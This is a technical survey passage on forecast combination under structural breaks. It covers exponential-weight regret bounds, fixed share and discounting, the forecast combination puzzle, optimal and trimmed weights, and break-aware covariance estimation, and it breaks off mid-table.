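Computer scientists arrived at similar weights while studying a different problem, prediction with expert advice. Each period, a learner sees the forecasts of N "experts", issues its own forecast and then observes the outcome. Around 1990, Littlestone and Warmuth proposed the weighted majority algorithm, and Vovk proposed the aggregating algorithm, later the subject of *A game of prediction with expert advice* (1998). Both algorithms lower an expert's weight by a factor that depends on its latest loss.

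The aim is to keep regret small, where regret is the combination's total loss minus that of the best forecaster in hindsight. In *How to Use Expert Advice*, Cesa-Bianchi, Freund, Haussler and colleagues (1997) studied the worst case for yes-or-no outcomes, without assuming anything about how the outcomes arise.

The central result covers any loss that lies between 0 and 1 and is convex, meaning that the loss of an average forecast is never more than the average of the losses. Squared and absolute errors both qualify. For N forecasters and T periods, the exponential form without forgetting then guarantees that

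regret ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8

The proof tracks W, the sum of exp(−ηLᵢ) over all the forecasters. W starts at N, because every Lᵢ is initially zero, and shrinks as losses accumulate.

1. In each period, W changes by the factor Σ wᵢ exp(−η × lossᵢ), where wᵢ is the current weight. A standard inequality, Hoeffding's lemma, shows that this factor is at most exp(−ηm + η²/8), where m is the weighted average of the losses.
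2. The combination's own loss is no more than m, because the loss is convex. If C is the combination's total loss, W therefore ends at no more than N × exp(−ηC + η²T/8).
3. W also ends at no less than exp(−ηL*), where L* is the total loss of the best forecaster, because that term is part of the sum.
4. Putting the two limits together and taking logarithms gives C − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

The term (ln N)/η comes from starting with equal weights and having to learn which forecast is best, and it falls as η rises. The term ηT/8 comes from reacting to every loss, and it grows with η. Their sum is smallest when the two are equal, at η = √(8 ln N / T), where the bound becomes √((T/2) ln N). *Lightweight Online Adaption for Time Series Foundation Model Forecasts* (Lee, Toner and colleagues, 2025) gives this version of the bound, citing a 2006 textbook by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi.

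The proof does not rely on a probability model, so it holds whether the outcomes come from a stable process, from one that breaks every year, or from an opponent who knows the weights and picks the most damaging outcome. This matters in a crisis, when assumptions about the data are least credible.

The simple average has no comparable protection. If one of six forecasters is always right and the other five miss by 1 in the same direction, the simple average misses by 5/6 every quarter. Over 26 quarters its total absolute error is 21.7, and its regret grows in proportion to T. The regret of exponential weights grows at most with the square root of T, so their average regret per period shrinks toward zero.

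### What the bound is worth

For 6 models and 26 quarters, the best η is 0.74 and the bound is √(13 × 1.79), or about 4.8. That is an average excess loss of 0.19 a quarter, on a scale where the worst possible loss is 1. Guaranteeing an average excess of 0.05 would take about 360 quarters, or 90 years. With daily data it would take about a year, so the theory is much more useful for electricity demand than for GDP. Going from 6 models to 60 raises the bound by only half, to 7.3.

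Squared errors allow a better bound. If all forecasts and outcomes lie in a range of length 1 and η is at most one half, the term ηT/8 disappears from the proof, because exp(−η × squared error) is then a concave function of the forecast. With η at one half, the regret is at most 2 ln N, or 3.6 for six forecasters, however many periods there are. Vovk's algorithm replaces the weighted average with a different formula for combining the forecasts and lowers the bound to (ln N)/2, or 0.9. Spread over 26 quarters, this is about 0.03 a quarter, which is a meaningful guarantee if the forecasts and outcomes do stay within the assumed range.

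Forecast errors in a crisis may exceed the range that the bound assumes. Suppose the combiner assumes no forecast of GDP growth will miss by more than 5 percentage points, so a squared error of 25 counts as a loss of 1. The general bound of 0.19 a quarter then equals 4.6 squared percentage points. If the best forecaster usually misses by 1 point, the combination's MSFE could be as high as 5.6 under the bound, compared with 1 for that forecaster.

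If misses reach 10 points, some losses are 4 on this scale. The general proof still holds if the gap between the largest and smallest loss in each period is at most 1, because Hoeffding's lemma limits only that gap. Misses of 9 and 10 meet this condition, with a gap of 0.76. Misses of 4 and 10 have a gap of 3.4, so the guarantee fails when the difference between forecasters matters most. The combiner could allow for misses of 10 from the start, but the bound is proportional to the largest possible loss, so it would become four times as large in squared percentage points. The recommended η would be a quarter as large, and the weights would respond more slowly in ordinary times.

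Long forecast horizons also weaken the guarantee, because errors are observed later. With quarterly forecasts made a year ahead, the combiner can run four separate combinations, one for each quarter of the year, but each uses only a quarter of the errors, so the total bound doubles from 4.8 to 9.7.

A more basic limitation is that regret compares the combination with the best single forecaster over the whole period. When the regime shifts, there may be no forecaster who is good throughout. Suppose forecaster A is exactly right for 13 quarters while B misses by 1 each quarter, and they then trade places for another 13. The table gives the total absolute error of several rules, with η = 0.5 for all the exponential ones.

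| Rule | Quarters 1–13 | Quarters 14–26 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0.0 | 13.0 | 13.0 |
| Simple average | 6.5 | 6.5 | 13.0 |
| Exponential weights, no forgetting | 1.6 | 11.9 | 13.5 |
| Exponential weights, δ = 0.9 | 2.0 | 6.2 | 8.2 |
| Fixed share, α = 0.04 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| A, then B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Exponential weights without forgetting have a regret of only 0.5, well within their guaranteed bound. They still perform slightly worse than the simple average, because the weights learned in the first half of the period make the forecasts worse in the second. Discounting reduces the loss by more than a third.

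The example suits adaptive weights because each forecaster is right for 13 quarters in a row. If A and B instead alternated every quarter, the simple average would again lose 13.0. Exponential weights would lose 14.6 without forgetting and 14.7 with δ = 0.9, because they would keep moving weight toward the forecaster who was about to be wrong.

### Fixed share

A stricter test compares the combination with the best sequence of forecasters. *Efficient Tracking of Large Classes of Experts*, for instance, defines regret as the combination's excess loss over the best strategy that divides the periods into blocks and follows a different forecaster in each. In *Tracking the Best Expert*, Herbster and Warmuth (1998) designed the fixed-share rule in the table for this comparison.

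After the exponential update, the rule takes a fraction α of every forecaster's weight and divides it equally among the others. With six forecasters and α = 0.04, even a forecaster with a terrible record keeps a weight of about 0.008. The small constant in the original form of dynamic model averaging, which economists later used to forecast through recessions, has a similar purpose.

Fixed share helps a forecaster with a low weight much more than discounting does. Suppose A's weight is 1,000 times B's. Discounting with δ = 0.9 reduces the ratio to about 500, while fixed share with α = 0.04 reduces it to 23. If B then begins to forecast better, it needs far fewer good quarters to catch up under fixed share. But B also keeps some weight while its forecasts are bad, so fixed share has the larger loss of the two in the first 13 quarters of the example.

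The guarantee follows from the earlier proof. Fixed share produces the same forecasts as exponential weights applied to every possible sequence of forecasters, such as "A for nine quarters, then C". A sequence with k switches starts with the weight

s = (1/N) × (α/(N − 1))ᵏ × (1 − α)^(T − 1 − k)

because each switch has a starting probability of α and each period without one has a probability of 1 − α. In the bound, ln(1/s) replaces ln N. The best α for k switches is k/(T − 1), the share of opportunities at which a switch happens.

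For 6 forecasters and 26 quarters, the bound rises from 4.8 with no switch to 9.9 with one and 12.5 with two (0.48 a quarter). With one switch, the guarantee is better than the original only if the best sequence's loss is more than 5.1 lower than the best single forecaster's, or about 0.2 a quarter. In the two-forecaster example, the difference was 13.

Herbster and Warmuth's method needs only one weight per forecaster and constant computing time per weight each period, even though the number of possible sequences of forecasters is enormous. They also give a version whose extra loss depends on the loss of the best sequence instead of the number of periods, so the extra loss does not grow during a long calm. The basic rule still requires a value of α, which depends on the number of switches. Later algorithms don't need to know that number and have bounds almost as good, but in the worst case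 every method incurs extra loss for each switch.

### Discounted regret

Chernov and Zhdanov kept the comparison with one forecaster but discounted the losses, so that a poor forecast long ago hardly counts against the combination. Discounted regret is the combination's discounted loss minus that of the forecaster with the lowest discounted loss. The argument with W carries over with one extra step, because raising the weights to the power δ can only bring them closer to equality. After a long record, it gives

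discounted regret ≤ (ln N)/η + η/(8(1 − δ))

The effective memory, 1/(1 − δ), replaces T, so the best η is √(8(1 − δ) ln N). Here η is the rate applied to the newest loss before the next round of discounting.

This guarantee holds at every date, which the original bound does not ensure. If one forecaster has been best for several half-lives, the combination must have done nearly as well recently, no matter who was best before. The combiner does not need to know the number of periods or guess the number of switches.

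But the guarantee weakens as the memory gets shorter. The table divides the bound for six forecasters by the effective memory to express it as an average excess per period on the 0-to-1 scale.

| δ | Effective memory | Bound on discounted regret | Average excess per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 9.5 | 0.09 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 4.2 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 3.0 | 0.30 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 0.52 |

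With δ = 0.7, the combination could on average do worse than the best recent forecaster by half the full range of losses and still satisfy the bound. At the start of a crisis, most of the discounted loss also still comes from the calm period before it, so the bound guarantees little about performance in the new conditions until crisis losses make up most of the total.

Lee and colleagues use two memory lengths to combine the forecasts of a large pretrained model and a small linear model that keeps learning from new data. One set of exponential weights uses all past losses and another uses only recent ones. A third set divides the influence between these two according to how well each has done, so the combination can favor the long memory in calm periods and the short one after a change. The system was more accurate than the pretrained model alone in all their experiments, and equal weights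 on the two forecasts performed poorly. However, some of the gain over the pretrained model must come from adding a second forecast rather than from adapting the weights.

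## The case for the simple average

The simple average ignores past errors, so a forecaster's run of luck or the last crisis cannot distort its weights. It needs no window, discount factor or learning rate, and it can include a new forecaster from the first day.

It also has a guarantee of its own. In every period, whatever the outcome,

squared error of the simple average = average squared error of the forecasters − average squared distance of their forecasts from the simple average

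The simple average's squared error equals the forecasters' average squared error minus the average squared distance of their forecasts from the simple average. It therefore never exceeds the forecasters' average squared error, and the simple average's advantage grows when they disagree. In the 1961 forecasts of the output index, the two squared errors averaged 6.10, and each forecast lay 2.3 from the simple average. Subtracting 2.3², or 5.29, from 6.10 leaves 0.81, the square of the simple average's error of 0.9. Like the regret bounds, this result needs no assumptions about the data, and it holds from the first month of a crisis. But it compares the combination with the forecasters' average performance, whereas the regret bounds compare it with the best forecaster.

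### The forecast combination puzzle

Stock and Watson (2004), in *Combination Forecasts of Output Growth in a Seven-Country Data Set*, named the forecast combination puzzle. They forecast output growth in the G7 countries using quarterly data from 1959 to 1999 and up to 73 predictors per country. Weigt and Wilfling (2018), in *An approach to increasing forecast-combination accuracy through VAR error modeling*, describe the set-up. Each individual forecast came from a regression of growth over the next two, four or eight quarters on past growth and a single predictor, such as an asset price or the money stock. The individual forecasts began in 1973 and the combined forecasts in 1981, so several years of past forecast errors were available when combination began. Stock and Watson compared five families of combinations, including simple ones such as the mean, weights based on discounted MSFEs,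 and weights that changed over time.

The individual forecasts were unstable over time and across countries, and on average they did worse than an autoregression, which uses only past growth. The combinations often did better than the autoregression. The most successful combinations, such as the mean, were the least sensitive to the recent performance of the individual forecasts. Stock and Watson found this hard to explain with the theory of combination in a stable environment. Weights that follow recent accuracy can adapt when the usefulness of predictors changes, but if it changes quickly enough, last year's errors are a poor guide to next year's.

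Weigt and Wilfling write that the time-varying weights performed best in this comparison. That fits Stock and Watson's conclusion if those weights moved only slowly, and it suggests that they did not have to be exactly equal.

Weigt and Wilfling improved on the simple average by correcting the forecasts and keeping the weights equal. They used all the forecasters' past errors to predict each one's next error, adjusted the forecasts to offset it, and averaged them. With one fixed specification for every country and horizon, this reduced MSFE by 5.1% relative to the simple average. Choosing the specification with hindsight raised the reduction to 17.9%, but most of that gain came from information that was not available when the forecasts were made.

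The puzzle also appears in survey forecasts. Elliott (2011), in *Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts*, used forecasts of real GDP from the quarterly US Survey of Professional Forecasters. He formed 9,015 groups of three forecasters who had at least 15 quarters in common, estimated optimal weights on the first two thirds of each group's record, and tested them on the rest. The simple average did better in more than half the groups. The estimated weights minimise squared error on the data used to estimate them, so the simple average could not have done better there.

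Genre, Kenny, Meyler and Timmermann (2013) studied the European Central Bank's survey in *Combining expert forecasts: Can anything beat the simple average?* Some of the more complicated methods gave promising results for the three variables they examined. But Qian and colleagues report that the improvement over the simple average became unclear once the evaluation included the financial crisis.

### What uncertain weights cost

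Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attribute the puzzle to estimation error in the weights. Claeskens and colleagues derive the cost of that error. Suppose that the estimated weight equals the optimal weight on average and is independent of the current forecasts. Its uncertainty then adds

var(weight) × var(difference between the two forecasts)

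to the expected squared error. If the weight and the forecasts are correlated, as they may be when they come from the same data, the combination can also be biased even though neither forecast is.

If two forecasts have error variances of 1 and 1.2 and an error correlation of 0.8, the optimal weight on the better forecast is 0.72. The optimal weights give an MSFE of 0.966, against 0.988 for the simple average, a gain of 0.022. Estimating the weight adds a penalty equal to its squared standard error times the variance of the difference between the forecasts, which is 0.447 here. A standard error of about 0.22 is therefore enough to cancel the gain.

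That figure is also the distance between the optimal weight and one half. Using one half instead of the optimal weight w* increases the error variance by (w* − ½)² × var(difference). The increase from estimating the weight is scaled by the same variance, so var(difference) cancels when the two increases are compared. Estimated weights are better only if their standard error is smaller than the distance from w* to one half. If forecasters disagree more in a crisis, both increases are larger, but the break-even point stays the same.

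The next table shows how much data this takes if the errors are normal and independent over time. The inverse-MSFE weights ignore the correlation, and their figures are approximate.

| Past errors available | Standard error of estimated optimal weight | MSFE, estimated optimal weights | MSFE, inverse-MSFE weights | MSFE, simple average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.35 | 1.020 | 0.982 | 0.988 |
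| 45 | 0.22 | 0.988 | 0.981 | 0.988 |
| 100 | 0.15 | 0.976 | 0.980 | 0.988 |
| 200 | 0.10 | 0.971 | 0.980 | 0.988 |

With five years of quarterly errors, the estimated optimal weights do worse than the better forecast alone, which has an MSFE of 1. They need about 11 years of errors to match the simple average. With a discount factor of 0.95, they would remain slightly worse than the simple average however long the record became, because the estimates would be only about as precise as those from 39 equally weighted errors.

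Inverse-MSFE weights require much less estimation. They beat the simple average even with 20 errors, which agrees with Smith and Wallis's advice to ignore the correlations. Estimation error is therefore a strong argument against estimated optimal weights but a weak one against the inverse-MSFE rule. A better objection is that the rule lowers the MSFE by less than 1% here. The size of the difference also matters for the puzzle itself. Claeskens and colleagues report that Smith and Wallis re-examined another study by Stock and Watson and concluded that the simple average's advantage there was too small to matter in practice.

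### Why there is often little to gain

Elliott points out that estimation error can explain the puzzle only if the possible gain from optimal weights is small. He shows that equal weights are exactly optimal whenever the variance of a forecaster's error plus its covariances with the other forecasters' errors is the same for every forecaster, even if the individual covariances differ. When this condition nearly holds, the gain is small enough for estimation error to outweigh it.

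The survey data suggest that such cases are common. Of 1,229 pairs of forecasters, only one had negatively correlated errors, and few had correlations below 0.4. The two error variances in a pair were usually similar. Elliott suggests this is partly because poor forecasters tend to leave the survey.

Forecast errors are highly correlated because forecasters miss the same surprises. Suppose that every error is the sum of a common shock with variance 1 and an independent individual error, with a variance of 0.5 for half the forecasters and 1 for the rest. With two forecasters, the simple average has an MSFE of 1.375 and optimal weights give 1.333, a gain of 3%. With 20 forecasters, the figures are 1.038 and 1.033, a gain of 0.4%. Elliott proves that this gain shrinks to zero as the number of forecasters grows, as long as the individual errors have no large common component of their own. Meanwhile,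 the increase in MSFE from estimating the weights gets larger. He puts it at roughly (N − 1)/T of the MSFE for N forecasters and T periods, or 19% for 20 forecasters and 100 quarters.

A recession that nobody foresees is a common shock, which adds the same error to every forecast. Weights that sum to one cannot reduce this shared error, so in such a quarter the choice of weights affects only the small part of the error that differs between forecasters.

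### When the ranking reverses

The simple average also limits the damage from a regime shift. If a break swaps the example's error variances of 1 and 1.2, the optimal weight falls from 0.72 to 0.28, but the simple average has an MSFE of 0.988 in both regimes. A combiner that uses the optimal weights before the break has an MSFE of 0.966, which is 0.022 lower than the simple average's. After the break, its MSFE is 1.055 until the weights adjust, which is 0.067 higher.

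This ratio of one to three holds for any two forecasts that swap places, because the old weight is twice as far from the new optimum as one half is, and the excess error variance grows with the square of that distance. In the earlier example with variances of 1 and 4, the gain was 0.45 and the loss 1.35. To beat the simple average, the combiner must have the right weights for more than three periods for every period with the wrong ones, even before accounting for estimation error.

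According to Qian and colleagues, Hendry and Clements showed in 2004 that estimated optimal weights can do worse than the simple average when every model is misspecified and its predictors undergo breaks. Qian and colleagues also cite a 2013 finding by Lahiri and co-authors that adjusting weights quickly in response to recent errors can hurt the combination when the forecasts' relative accuracy is unstable.

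### Reasons to doubt the puzzle

Some of the simple average's success may come from the way researchers test it. Frazier and colleagues (2023), in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, argue that the usual tests of predictive accuracy can have low power when they compare combinations, which favours the simple average. In the two-forecast example, even if the combiner knew the perfect weights, a two-sided test at the 5% level would need about 670 quarters of data for an even chance of detecting their advantage. Finding no significant difference over 80 quarters is therefore weak evidence about which weights are better.

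Researchers also usually choose good forecasts before they average them. Qian and colleagues simulated this by ranking regression models and combining only the best. AFTER, the undiscounted exponential method, had almost the same error as the simple average when they kept the top 10% of models, and up to 5.5% lower error when they kept the top 80%. In another simulation, adding a useless or redundant forecast to two informative ones made the simple average less accurate but hardly changed AFTER's accuracy. Survey forecasters have normally screened their own models, so the simple average may look more robust in surveys than it would with an unfiltered set of forecasts.

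Qian and colleagues also distinguish two aims. "Combining for adaptation" means trying to match the best individual forecast when it is already about as good as any combination, which is what AFTER is designed to do. "Combining for improvement" means trying to beat every individual forecast, which is possible when the forecasts contain different information. If two forecasts use different, equally useful predictors, the simple average can beat both of them, and so it can also beat AFTER. If one forecast comes from the true model and the other from a constant, the simple average wastes half its weight on the constant, and AFTER generally does better.

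### Simulations with breaks

When conditions change, a shorter memory can reverse the results. Qian and colleagues simulated a series in which each value depended on the previous four values for the first 50 periods, the previous two for the next 50, and only the last one for the final 50. They combined forecasts from six autoregressions, with one to six lags. The table shows each method's average squared error over the last 100 periods divided by that of the simple average, so a figure below 1 means the method did better.

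| Errors used for the weights | Regression | Inverse MSFE | AFTER |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.026 | 1.005 | 1.047 |
| Last 40 | 1.060 | 0.992 | 0.991 |
| Last 20 | 1.64 | 0.980 | 0.952 |

Every method did worse than the simple average when it used all past errors. With only the last 20 errors, inverse-MSFE weights beat the simple average by 2% and AFTER beat it by about 5%. The regression weights got worse because six coefficients need more than 20 observations. Their figure of 1.64 has a standard error of 0.42.

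Gains of this size may not appear in ordinary data. Qian and colleagues describe drawing the coefficients at random between 0 and 1. If they drew them independently and without further restrictions, the four coefficients in the first regime would add up to more than 1 in 23 out of 24 cases, and a sum above 1 makes a series grow explosively.

Zhao (2015), in *The Robustness of Forecast Combination in Unstable Environments*, found much worse results for AFTER. He simulated the errors of 5 or 30 forecasters over 300 periods as the sum of a common shock, a bias and an individual error. When 30 forecasters were equally good throughout, AFTER's MSFE could be five to ten times that of the simple average. The next table gives relative MSFEs in less stable conditions, with a 24-period window for estimating error variances.

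| Conditions | Inverse MSFE, 5 forecasters | Inverse MSFE, 30 forecasters | AFTER, 5 forecasters | AFTER, 30 forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One break in large biases | 0.966 | 0.952 | 1.065 | 1.002 |
| Three breaks in error variances | 0.930 | 0.976 | 2.088 | 2.557 |
| Gradual change in error variances | 0.957 | 0.985 | 1.738 | 1.718 |
| Frequent large common shocks | 0.986 | 0.997 | 1.088 | 1.041 |
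| Occasional outliers from all forecasters | 0.891 | 0.921 | 1.429 | 1.194 |

Inverse-MSFE weights beat the simple average in all of these conditions, usually by a few percent, but lost to it by about 1% or less when good and bad forecasters gradually traded places. After the break in biases, their MSFE relative to the simple average rose by 4%, compared with more than 30% for a version of AFTER designed to resist outliers. At the end of the simulation, 120 periods after the break, that version was still 10% worse than before the break.

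The two studies differ partly because they applied their windows to different quantities. Qian and colleagues computed AFTER's weights from the last 20 errors alone. Zhao used a window only for the variance estimates and still based the weights on all the evidence from the start. He found that a shorter window hardly helped AFTER and recommended resetting it to equal weights periodically or after an apparent break.

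The forecasts also differed. Qian and colleagues' autoregressions were variants of one model, and in each regime some of them included all the relevant lags, so the main task was to find a good one. The individual errors of Zhao's forecasters were independent, so they largely cancel in an average of 30. AFTER loses that benefit when it concentrates weight on a few forecasters.

Zhao tested his advice on the Survey of Professional Forecasters, using data from 1968–1990 and from 2000 on. He sorted forecasters into five groups by past accuracy, averaged the forecasts within each group, combined the group averages and reset AFTER every five years. For forecasts one quarter ahead, the ratio of AFTER's MSFE to that of the simple average was 0.58 for consumer price inflation and 0.81 to 0.98 for the other variables. At longer horizons the ratio ranged from 0.90 to 1.14, with no consistent gain.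 Combining groups instead of individuals lowered the MSFE by about 8% on average. Zhao also tried a ten-year window and other participation rules and judged his main settings the best balance for these data, so look-ahead may account for a little of the gains, although he reports that his conclusions did not depend on the settings.

### The simple average as a candidate

Qian and colleagues propose treating the simple average as another forecast to combine, so that a combiner need not choose between equal and estimated weights in advance. Their "multi-level AFTER" first combines the forecasts in three ways, by simple average, by AFTER and by regression, and then applies AFTER to the three results. Under certain conditions on the errors, its average squared error exceeds that of the simple average by at most a constant divided by the number of periods.

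They tried it on the Survey of Professional Forecasters, with 13 to 19 forecasters, and reserved the first 20 quarters for the initial weights. The table shows MSFEs relative to the simple average, averaged over horizons of one to four quarters, using one of their two methods for filling in missing forecasts.

| Variable and period | Regression | Inverse MSFE | AFTER | Multi-level AFTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
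| GDP price inflation, 1968–1990 | 1.88 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Real GDP growth, 1968–1990 | 1.64 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 1.01 |
| Unemployment, 1968–1990 | 1.79 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| GDP price inflation, 2000–2013 | 5.70 | 1.00 | 1.15 | 1.02 |
| Real GDP growth, 2000–2013 | 6.55 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.02 |
| Unemployment, 2000–2013 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

Multi-level AFTER kept nearly all of AFTER's gains and avoided most of its losses. Inverse-MSFE weights were about as safe but gained less. The regression was often far worse than the simple average, as one would expect when it has to estimate up to 19 weights from little more than 20 quarters.

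The upper level can still be slow to adapt after a break, because it too uses AFTER without discounting. If the simple average has done slightly worse than another candidate for many years, its weight may be close to zero when a crisis makes it useful. As a cruder safeguard, Zhao suggests mixing AFTER's forecast with the simple average, giving the latter a small but meaningful weight whatever its record.

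Averaging the estimated optimal weights with equal weights can give a lower MSFE than using either alone. In the two-forecast example with 20 past errors, the MSFE is 1.020 with the estimated optimal weights and 0.988 with the simple average. Averaging the two sets of weights lowers it to 0.985, because this cuts the variance of the estimated weight by three quarters while keeping half of the move toward the optimum.

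## The case for optimal weights and for modelling the change itself

Weights based on past accuracy can count the same information many times. Suppose ten forecasters are equally accurate, each with an error variance of 1. Nine of them use similar models, so their errors have a correlation of 0.9, while the tenth's errors are uncorrelated with theirs. A rule based only on accuracy gives everyone a weight of 0.1, and the combination has an MSFE of 0.75. The optimal weights are 0.48 for the tenth forecaster and 0.06 for each of the others, which lowers the MSFE to 0.48. No choice of discount factor can achieve this gain, because it comes from the correlations, which neither the inverse nor the exponential form uses.

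Exponential weights also change only after a forecaster's errors have made the combined forecast worse, and they discount the last crisis along with the rest of the past. A combiner with a model of the change could use other data to detect a recession and shift weight early to the forecasters who did well in the last one.

### Optimal weights for many forecasts

For more than two forecasts, the optimal weights come from the covariance matrix of the errors, Σ. Its diagonal holds each forecaster's error variance, and the other entries hold the covariances between pairs. If ι is a column of ones, the optimal weights are

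w = Σ⁻¹ι / (ι′Σ⁻¹ι)

The combiner inverts the matrix, sums each row of the inverse, and divides each sum by their total. If the covariances are zero, this is the inverse-MSFE rule.

Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, give an example with three forecasters whose errors have variances of 1, 3 and 5 and pairwise correlations of 0.9. The optimal weights are 1.6, −0.2 and −0.4. These weights produce an MSFE of 0.46, compared with 1 for the best forecaster and 2.57 for the simple average.

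Granger and Ramanathan showed in 1984 that a regression can also estimate the weights. The combiner regresses past outcomes on the forecasts:

outcome = w₀ + w₁ × forecast 1 + w₂ × forecast 2 + error

In the most general version, the intercept w₀ corrects any constant bias, and the weights need not sum to one. This version always fits the past at least as well as any other fixed weights, including equal ones, but it often forecasts worse, as in Qian and colleagues' survey results.

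### Negative weights

Negative weights may be most useful in a crisis. If every forecaster is too optimistic, no combination with weights between zero and one can match the outcome. Even in ordinary times, outcomes often fall outside the range of forecasts. Radchenko and colleagues found that GDP growth fell outside the range of all the one-year-ahead forecasts in the European Central Bank's survey in 83% of periods.

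Suppose a shared surprise with variance 1 affects forecaster B's error 1.5 times as much as A's, and each also has an independent error with variance 0.1. The optimal weights are 1.89 on A and −0.89 on B. If a recession makes A miss by −5 and B by −7.5, the combination misses by only −2.8, while the simple average misses by −6.25. But this works only if B is still more exposed than A to the shared surprise. If B misses by −2.5 instead, the combination misses by −7.2, a larger error than either forecast's.

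The weights are also very sensitive to small changes in accuracy when forecasts are similar. Suppose two forecasters have typical errors of 1 and 1.05, with a correlation of 0.98. The optimal weights are 1.65 and −0.65. If the typical errors swap, the weights swap too, although the forecasters are almost equally good in both cases. Even the optimal combination has an MSFE only 2% below that of the better forecaster.

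In a regression, the variance of an estimated weight is proportional to 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the two forecasts. At a correlation of 0.98, the standard error is five times as large as for uncorrelated forecasts. Estimated weights can therefore be large and negative by chance.

### Trimming

The usual remedy is to set negative weights to zero and rescale the rest. This makes the weights less variable but biases them if the optimal weight is negative. In one of Radchenko and colleagues' simulations, with 30 observations, the optimal weight on one of two forecasts was −0.29. Trimming at zero removed almost all the variance of the estimated weight, but the bias outweighed this benefit. Trimming at −0.26 worked best, with an MSFE of 1.123, close to the 1.107 of the true optimal weights.

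The best threshold was near the optimal weight, which someone combining forecasts does not know. Radchenko and colleagues therefore propose choosing the threshold that would have worked best on earlier forecasts. They tested this on 16 quarters of the European Central Bank's survey, from 2014 to 2018. The table shows MSFEs relative to the simple average. The last column uses their most successful method, which limits the sum of the weights' absolute values.

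| Forecast | No trimming | No negative weights | Limit chosen from earlier data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation, 1 year ahead | 8.96 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| GDP growth, 1 year ahead | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Unemployment, 1 year ahead | 1.07 | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| Inflation, 2 years ahead | 3.81 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| GDP growth, 2 years ahead | 5.34 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Unemployment, 2 years ahead | 4.63 | 0.98 | 0.87 |

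Without trimming, the estimated weights ranged from −30 to 25, and the combination usually did worse than the simple average. Ruling out negative weights during estimation was enough for the combination to beat the simple average in all six cases. Conflitti, De Mol and Giannone, in *Optimal Combination of Survey Forecasts*, likewise find that optimal weights can be used with many forecasters if the weights must be positive and sum to one.

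These results are the best evidence here for optimal weights, but they come from a calm period, and Radchenko and colleagues used revised data where possible, which is a form of look-ahead. The gains also depend on the method. When they trimmed the weights after estimating them, with thresholds chosen from earlier data, the one-year inflation forecasts were 16–24% worse than the simple average. Choosing the limit with hindsight could also have exaggerated the gains. For one-year unemployment forecasts, the best fixed limit gave a ratio of 0.20, compared with 0.46 for the limit chosen in advance.

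### Covariances that change at breaks

Lee and Seregina (2024), in *Combining Forecasts under Structural Breaks Using Graphical LASSO*, try to make the full covariance matrix of forecast errors usable and let it change. One of their applications has 57 forecasters of euro-area GDP growth, so they have to estimate 1,653 distinct variances and covariances from 30 to 50 quarters of errors. A plain estimate from so few quarters has no inverse, which the formula for optimal weights requires.

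Their solution relies on the fact that forecasters mostly share the same surprises. Once the shared part of the errors is removed, most pairs of forecasters may have little left in common. The method has five steps:

1. Predict each forecaster's average error from its past errors and subtract it.
2. Use principal components to find the few common factors that explain most of the remaining errors, and estimate how strongly each forecaster responds to them. Errors from before a break get a lower weight, chosen by cross-validation.
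3. Estimate the inverse covariance matrix of what is left. A penalty called the graphical LASSO sets weak links between forecasters to exactly zero. Another penalty keeps the matrices on either side of a break similar unless the data show a clear difference.
4. Combine the common and individual parts into an inverse covariance matrix for the whole errors in each regime.
5. Put the current regime's matrix into the formula for optimal weights.

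Lee and Seregina's method builds on exponential discounting by adding correlations and breaks. It multiplies each error by 0.98 for every quarter of its age, so squared errors and products of errors shrink by a factor of about 0.96 each quarter. This is equivalent to a δ of 0.96, with a half-life of about 17 quarters.

Lee and Seregina define regimes in two ways. In the first, they use statistical tests to identify up to three break dates, and a past regime never returns. In the second, the regime depends on whether the latest outcome is above its average over the previous year. The second definition allows regimes to recur, so the combiner can use evidence from earlier episodes, but they note that it does not separate recessions from expansions.

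Lee and Seregina compared the method with the simple average and many other estimators on survey forecasts two quarters ahead, using data from 1999 to 2024. For GDP growth and inflation, the version with changing regimes was among the statistically best methods for most estimation window lengths. For unemployment, the version without regimes did better. They attribute this to the strong breaks in growth and inflation after the financial crisis and the pandemic, which unemployment did not have. Recurring regimes beat one-off breaks for inflation and unemployment, and the two performed similarly for GDP growth. Using common factors without the penalty on weak links gave some of the worst results.

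In a second application, they combined 125 simple models of US monthly data and tested the forecasts from 2012 onward. Allowing for regime changes significantly improved forecasts of two price indexes and unemployment, but not of industrial production. A simple autoregression was also among the best methods, so the combination did not always clearly outperform a single basic model.

The comparisons cover whole test periods, with no separate results for recessions. With survey data, only the 30-quarter window has a test period that starts early enough to include the 2008 recession. Lee and Seregina also introduced some look-ahead by keeping forecasters who responded regularly over the full sample, which includes years after the forecasts being tested.

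The main difficulty is detecting a break soon enough. Lee and Seregina's break tests require at least 10% of the observations on each side of a break, or four quarters in a 40-quarter window, so a short recession could end before the tests could date its start. In the 2023 version of their paper, they acknowledge that breaks near the end of the sample are hard to detect and that the method covers only breaks that have already happened.

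### Fading or dropping old evidence

The best way to weight past observations depends on how conditions change. Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich (2011), in *Optimal Forecasts in the Presence of Structural Breaks*, studied this problem for a single model. If the mean of a series drifts a little every period, following a random walk, the best weights decline exponentially with age. If the mean jumps once, the best weights are constant before the break and constant at a higher level after it.

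Suppose there are 90 observations before a break and 10 after it, and the mean jumps by one standard deviation of the noise. Each new observation should count 91 times as much as an old one. If the jump is half as large, each new observation should count 23.5 times as much, and the old data still get 28% of the total weight. Giving the old data some weight adds some bias but reduces the variance by more.

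With several breaks, the optimal weight per observation is not always highest in the latest regime. If the mean was below its current level in one past regime and above it in another, extra weight on the first can cancel the bias from the second.

These weights require the date and size of the break. In simulations with 100 observations, Pesaran and colleagues compared them with exponential weights that decline by 5% a period. The table gives MSFEs relative to weighting all observations equally.

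| Observations since break | Size of break (standard deviations) | Step weights, break known | Step weights, break estimated | Exponential weights |
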